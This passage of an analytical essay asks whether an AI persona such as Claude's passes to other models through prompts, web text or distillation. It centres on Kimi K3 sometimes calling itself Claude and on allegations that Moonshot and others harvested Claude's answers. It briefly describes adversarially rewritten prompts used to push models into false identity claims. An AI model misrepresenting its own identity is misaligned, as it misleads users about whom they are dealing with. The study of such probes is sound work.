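Developers can also make a prompt's effect permanent. In *It's Just a Small Weapon* (2026), researchers put a constitution in the instructions of OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-20b and had it answer questions to which the rules applied. They kept the answers that followed the rules, then trained the model on them without the constitution. The training is meant to make the model behave as if the document were still there. If the prompted and trained models behave the same way and their characters come from the same document, it would be odd to call only the trained model's character real. Permanence matters a great deal to users, but it isn't evidence of where a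 character came from.

On the pattern view, a persona can be temporary, provided that the whole pattern is present while the prompt lasts. GLM as Claude doesn't meet that condition, because its style is a caricature and its conduct is no more like Claude's than like GPT-5.2's. Beckmann and Butlin further suggest that a role may not count as a persona unless the model adopts a stable profile that we could recognise in other contexts. Many played roles would fail this requirement, though a companion with a long file of instructions might meet it. Many users already think of companions roughly this way, and *"Death" of a Chatbot* (2026) found some who described the model as a medium through which their companion spoke. But *When AI Companions Disappear* (2026), a study of users in China, describes a transfer that kept a companion's persona and history and lost its habit of sending messages first.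 That loss alone changed how the companion was present in the user's life.

The July experiment supports the claim that a prompt passes on only a name and a manner. Names transferred easily, manner transferred in a distorted form, and the apparent gain in honesty had little to do with Claude. The claim has more trouble explaining the Voldemort case, because GPT-4.1's answers to moral questions changed with the role. Defenders of the claim could reply that GPT-4.1 already knew Voldemort's values, but then a prompt should also be able to call up an assistant's values if the recipient model has learned them well enough.

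If a persona's features have to come from the source model, as the copying view holds, the prompt "You are Claude" transfers almost none of them. It can reveal what an earlier route transferred, which in GLM's case seems to be a mixture of Claude's real habits and exaggeration. Pasting in Claude's actual replies would transfer some of its manner for as long as they stayed in the context.

On the normal-production view, a rival model prompted to act as Claude can't have Claude's persona, because Anthropic made that persona by training. But Rob's instructions and records of their conversations helped to produce Lani, on top of a model that OpenAI had trained for other purposes. When he pasted them into Claude, he repeated much of the process that had made her. So even on this view, the strictest of the four, the use of pasted text is no reason to deny that Claude could have Lani's persona,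 and any such denial would have to be based on the change of model.

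## When several routes are at work at once: the case of Kimi K3

Kimi K3 could have learned about Claude by more than one route. Its pre-training text almost certainly included web pages about Claude, Anthropic accuses Moonshot of collecting millions of Claude's answers, and any user can tell K3 that it is Claude. In July 2026, K3 sometimes introduced itself as Claude without being told to, so the possible explanations are the web pages, distillation from Claude's answers, or both.

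### Joint causes, overdetermination and pre-emption

Two causes are joint when the effect needs both of them. A safe-deposit box opens only if the customer and a bank clerk both turn their keys. In overdetermination, both causes operate and either would have been enough, as when two bullets hit a man's heart at the same instant. In pre-emption, one cause produces the effect before the other can, as when Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle and Suzy's smashes it first, so Billy's flies through the place where the bottle stood.

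We can test for joint causes by removing one and seeing whether the effect still happens, but this test doesn't work for the other two kinds. For example, Suzy's rock broke the bottle, but Billy's would have broken it if she hadn't thrown hers.

To find out how web text and Claude's answers combine, researchers could train four copies of a model: one with both, one with each alone, and one with neither. If *r* is how often a copy calls itself Claude, the interaction between the two causes is

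*I* = *r*(both) − *r*(web only) − *r*(answers only) + *r*(neither)

If only the copy trained on both calls itself Claude, and it does so half the time, *I* is 50 percentage points and the causes are joint. If every copy except the one trained on neither calls itself Claude half the time, *I* is −50 points and either cause is enough. The OLMo fine-tuning experiment looks more like the joint case, since training on Claude's answers brought out a name that OLMo had already learned.

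Pre-emption would produce the same four rates as overdetermination, so researchers would also have to vary the details of each cause to tell the two apart. A heavier rock would have changed how the bottle broke only if Suzy had thrown it. Similarly, researchers could alter a habit in Claude's answers and see whether the recipient's habit changed to match.

### Whether two stages make a chain deviant

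On the copying view, web text and distillation may together carry a persona that neither would carry alone. A model can learn Claude's character from conversations posted online, and training on Claude's answers can then lead it to present that character as its own. In combination, the two stages can meet Sperber's conditions for copying.

The two stages don't by themselves make the chain deviant. If Gray's story brings back Kent's own memory of his accident, Kent is still remembering it, even though he needed a prompt. A recipient could similarly have learned Claude's character from Claude's own words but need further training to bring it out.

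The chain is deviant, however, if the character came from gossip, because Claude's answers would then bring out traits that other people had invented.

A mismatch between versions is harder to judge. In McDonnell's newspaper case, today's earthquake knocks down an old paper, and Steve forms a true belief from the paper's headline about a different earthquake. Answers from Claude Fable, Anthropic's top generally available model, might similarly bring out a character that K3 had learned from conversations with Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Anthropic presumably trained both versions towards a similar character, so K3's resemblance to Fable wouldn't be pure luck, as the truth of Steve's belief was. The causal chain could transmit traits that the two versions share, but it would be deviant for any trait that K3 shared only with Fable.

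### The accusations against Moonshot

In its February 2026 accusation, Anthropic attributed most of the exchanges, over 13 million, to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot and about 150,000 to DeepSeek. It traced Moonshot's exchanges by matching request metadata to the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff, and said that Moonshot later tried to reconstruct Claude's reasoning. None of the three companies had replied publicly when TechInformed reported the accusation.

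The number of exchanges doesn't reliably show how much of Claude's character they contain. According to Anthropic, DeepSeek had Claude write "censorship-safe" alternatives to questions about dissidents and party leaders, probably to train its own models to avoid such subjects. A model trained on those alternatives could learn evasiveness from Claude's writing, even though Claude isn't normally evasive about these subjects.

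Moonshot released K3 on 16 July. According to Quartz, the company claimed that only Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 were more capable overall. On 22 July, Michael Kratsios, director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, wrote that the government had information that Moonshot had distilled Fable to develop K3. He also said that Moonshot had built a platform for switching between methods of access to avoid detection.

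Shen (2026) reports in *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3* that several researchers were sceptical and pointed to a lack of evidence. In SiliconANGLE's *Senior White House official accuses Moonshot AI of copying Anthropic’s leading frontier* (2026), Snorkel AI co-founder Braden Hancock says that Fable had been publicly available only since 1 July. He thinks two weeks was too little time to collect the data, train a model and release it. Nathan Lambert of the Allen Institute argues that if training on another model's answers were enough to produce a model like K3, everyone could catch up that way.

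Moonshot didn't respond to requests for comment, but its employee Randy Xia replied to Kratsios in public. Xia joked that creating a new frontier model in 15 days would be a Guinness world record, according to 华尔街见闻's *白宫高官指控Kimi“偷师”Anthropic，Kimi员工回怼*. China's Ministry of Commerce also rejected the accusation. It denied that Chinese companies had distilled American models while arguing that distillation was common in both countries, according to the summary accompanying *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter’s Question about the United States*, a translation by CSET, a Georgetown University research centre.

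The argument about timing has two weaknesses. Anthropic first launched Fable on 9 June, although it was unavailable for much of the time before 1 July. More importantly, the argument only addresses whether Fable could explain K3's abilities. Moonshot could have trained K3 on older Claude models' answers months earlier, and a model needs far less data to pick up a name than to become good at programming. In the OLMo experiment, 1,000 answers were enough for the model to pick up the name.

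Anthropic made further allegations on 10 September in its *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), attributing over 23 million exchanges between May and July to Moonshot. Anthropic also said that over ten days, Moonshot had forwarded almost 300,000 of its customers' requests to Claude and presented Claude's answers to those customers as Kimi's. Moonshot allegedly saved some of these exchanges and extracted Claude's reasoning from them for training.

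Anthropic accused DeepSeek, too, of forwarding requests, from selected users of coding tools. MiniMax allegedly used a shell company to sell access to Anthropic's and OpenAI's models, and Anthropic believes it did so to collect the conversations. 林 (2026), in *Kimi被指找Claude代答，中國AI自主能力受質疑*, reports that Moonshot declined to comment to Bloomberg and that DeepSeek didn't reply to a request sent outside office hours.

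These allegations don't support what Kratsios said about Fable. Anthropic says most of the requests Moonshot forwarded went to Opus models, and it describes only one attempt to distill Fable, by Zhipu, the maker of GLM. Zhipu wanted to copy Fable's skill at finding and exploiting software flaws, but gave up because of the model's safeguards.

If the allegation about forwarding is true, a Kimi service might also call itself Claude because Claude is answering. 林 distinguishes passing a customer's question to another company's model from distillation, after which the recipient writes its own answers. Forwarding a question to Claude transfers nothing into Kimi's weights, and the answer "I'm Claude" is true.

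### What K3 called itself

On 17 July, Berczi and Kim asked K3 directly who it was ten times, with an empty system prompt. It answered Kimi six times and Claude four times. When they repeated the question on 20 July, it answered Kimi all ten times. They also found no claims to be Claude in 40 answers from the tests they repeated that day. If K3 had still been naming Claude in 15% of comparable answers, the probability of getting none in 40 would have been

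0.85⁴⁰ ≈ 0.0015

or about one in 670. Something had almost certainly changed, and Berczi and Kim suspect a fix on Moonshot's servers. A hidden instruction that gave K3 its proper name, for instance, could have stopped the claims without changing anything in the weights.

The same change could have happened because Moonshot stopped forwarding requests to Claude. Anthropic doesn't say when its ten-day period was, so the dates can't rule this out. K3's frequent em dashes in the deception scenarios are some evidence against this explanation, since Claude Sonnet 4.6 used none. But those scenarios used different questions, and the forwarded requests mostly went to Opus rather than Sonnet.

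Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, tested K3 at about the same time. K3 named Claude in seven of 48 answers (15%), while the Qwen and GPT models he used for comparison never did in 48 answers each. Most of K3's claims came in response to one wording of the question, so the 15% partly reflects the mix of questions. A survey without that wording could have found almost no such claims.

Greenblatt also tried prefilling, in which the experimenter writes the start of the assistant's reply and the model continues it. In these tests, K3 sometimes identified itself with a string such as "claude-opus-4-5-20251101", which developers use to request a particular version of Claude. The real Claude models don't give their own current identifiers this way, so this is some evidence that Moonshot's servers weren't simply forwarding Greenblatt's questions to Claude.

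The comparison with Qwen is of limited help. K3 and Qwen could both have learned Claude's name from the web, but Alibaba may have trained Qwen more firmly to call itself Qwen. Anthropic also accuses Alibaba of collecting over 151 million exchanges between May and July, and of using Claude's reasoning to train Qwen 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7. If Anthropic is right and Greenblatt tested one of those versions, Qwen was a distilled model that didn't call itself Claude.

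### Why two earlier studies disagreed

Before K3 appeared, researchers had tried to infer a model's origins from its name and its answers. In 2024, Li and colleagues blamed hallucination when models gave the wrong name, but they also suggested that a model without enough training about its identity falls back on pre-training text that mentions other models. Their term "hallucination" can therefore include the web route.

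Lee, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Quantification of Large Language Model Distillation*, reached a different conclusion from similar evidence. They started with 50 prompts designed to make a model depart from its usual account of itself, and a program repeatedly rewrote them to make them more effective. Another model checked the answers for false claims about identity. In a separate test, a model scored from 1 to 5 how closely each assistant's answers resembled GPT-4o's in style, logical structure and content.

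DeepSeek V3, GLM-4-Plus and Qwen-Max gave the most suspicious answers about their identity. Qwen-Max often mentioned Claude 3.5 Sonnet. For similarity to GPT-4o, DeepSeek V3 scored 4.10 and Qwen-Max 4.17, close to the 4.24 of an earlier version of GPT-4o, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 3.74. Lee and colleagues concluded that most well-known models were highly distilled, with Claude, Google's Gemini and ByteDance's Doubao as exceptions.

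One of their own results casts doubt on this interpretation. The largest Qwen2.5 base model falsely claimed another identity in about 21% of attempts, but the post-trained version never did. For Llama 3.1 70B, the figures were about 29% and 8%. Lee and colleagues took this to mean that base models were more distilled. But when developers train a model on another assistant's answers, they normally do so during post-training, so web text is a more natural explanation for what the base models said. Post-training may then have taught them their correct names.

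A related problem is that the similarity score would also rise if two companies had trained their assistants on similar web pages or rewarded the same sort of answer. The score does respond to imitation. When Lee and colleagues checked it by training a small Qwen model on their own evaluation data, the model's score on one set of questions rose from 3.55 after one pass through the data to 4.22 after three.

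### What could separate the routes

The earlier Kimi models named Claude in nearly all their wrong answers, which is better evidence than a single wrong name. A model that had learned only from the web would be more likely to name ChatGPT, if its pre-training text resembled OLMo's.

But a developer can create this consistency by accident. Suppose 90 of a model's wrong answers name ChatGPT and ten name Claude, and its developer then trains it never to call itself ChatGPT. If nothing else changes, all the remaining wrong answers will name Claude. Greenblatt found some reason to suspect that this happened to K3. Among the mentions in K3's hidden reasoning of a creator it shouldn't claim, OpenAI appeared three times as often as Anthropic.

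The dated identifier is more specific, because few ordinary conversations contain it. It would appear in software logs of requests to Claude, and in coding sessions where the system prompt states Claude's version. This fits Anthropic's account of what Moonshot collected. It also points to Opus 4.5, whose identifier is dated November 2025, so it is not evidence that K3 learned from Fable.

Still, a web crawler could have collected the identifier from public text, since developers publish code and documentation that contain such strings, and people share records of coding sessions online. To use the identifier as a test of the route, researchers would need to know how often it occurs in public text and whether a model trained on that text ever gives it as its own name. An identifier that Anthropic had never published would be much stronger evidence.

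The identifier is also weak evidence about whether K3 has Claude's persona. K3 gave it in an answer about itself, which Claude doesn't normally do. Records about Claude can reveal where a recipient's training data came from without passing on any of Claude's character.

Manner and conduct are more relevant to the question, and K3 is only partly like Claude in these. Without a system prompt, its answers to personality questionnaires were statistically indistinguishable from Sonnet 4.6's on seven of eight traits. But GLM's were almost as close, which suggests that many assistants have much the same personality. K3 also rarely used Claude's typical honesty preface. Berczi and Kim suggest that any Claude material in its training had merged into a single default character. That would fit with how little K3's answers changed when they told it "You are Claude".

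Greenblatt thought that K3 expressed its values in language like Claude's, but that its hidden reasoning read more like an OpenAI model's. This fits poorly with Anthropic's allegation that Moonshot sought Claude's reasoning. Moonshot may have rewritten the reasoning it collected or used it in other models, or K3 may have learned from several assistants. Axios' *White House draws new AI line on China* reports that OpenAI's co-founder Greg Brockman thought it too early to say whether recent Chinese models had learned from GPT systems.

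Even a clear difference in style wouldn't rule out distillation. Anthropic says Moonshot mainly wanted help with coding, tool use and reasoning. A model could learn a lot from that material without learning how Claude talks to someone who is lonely or asks for advice. Researchers would do better to look for Claude's habits in the kind of work the exchanges covered, such as how a model comments its code or when it stops to ask a question.

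Moonshot's training records would be the most direct evidence, because they could show which of Claude's answers it used, at what stage, and whether it changed the names first. Anthropic's logs show which requests reached Claude and what Claude answered, but the logs alone don't show what Moonshot later put into K3. In its September account, Anthropic says that Moonshot extracted Claude's reasoning to train its models, but doesn't name K3.

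Moonshot promised to publish K3's weights on 27 July. Anyone who runs a published copy on their own machines can be sure that nobody is forwarding the questions to Claude or adding a hidden prompt, so if that copy calls itself Claude, the cause is in its training. If it doesn't, the July answers could still have come from either K3 or Claude, because Moonshot may have corrected the name before publishing the weights.
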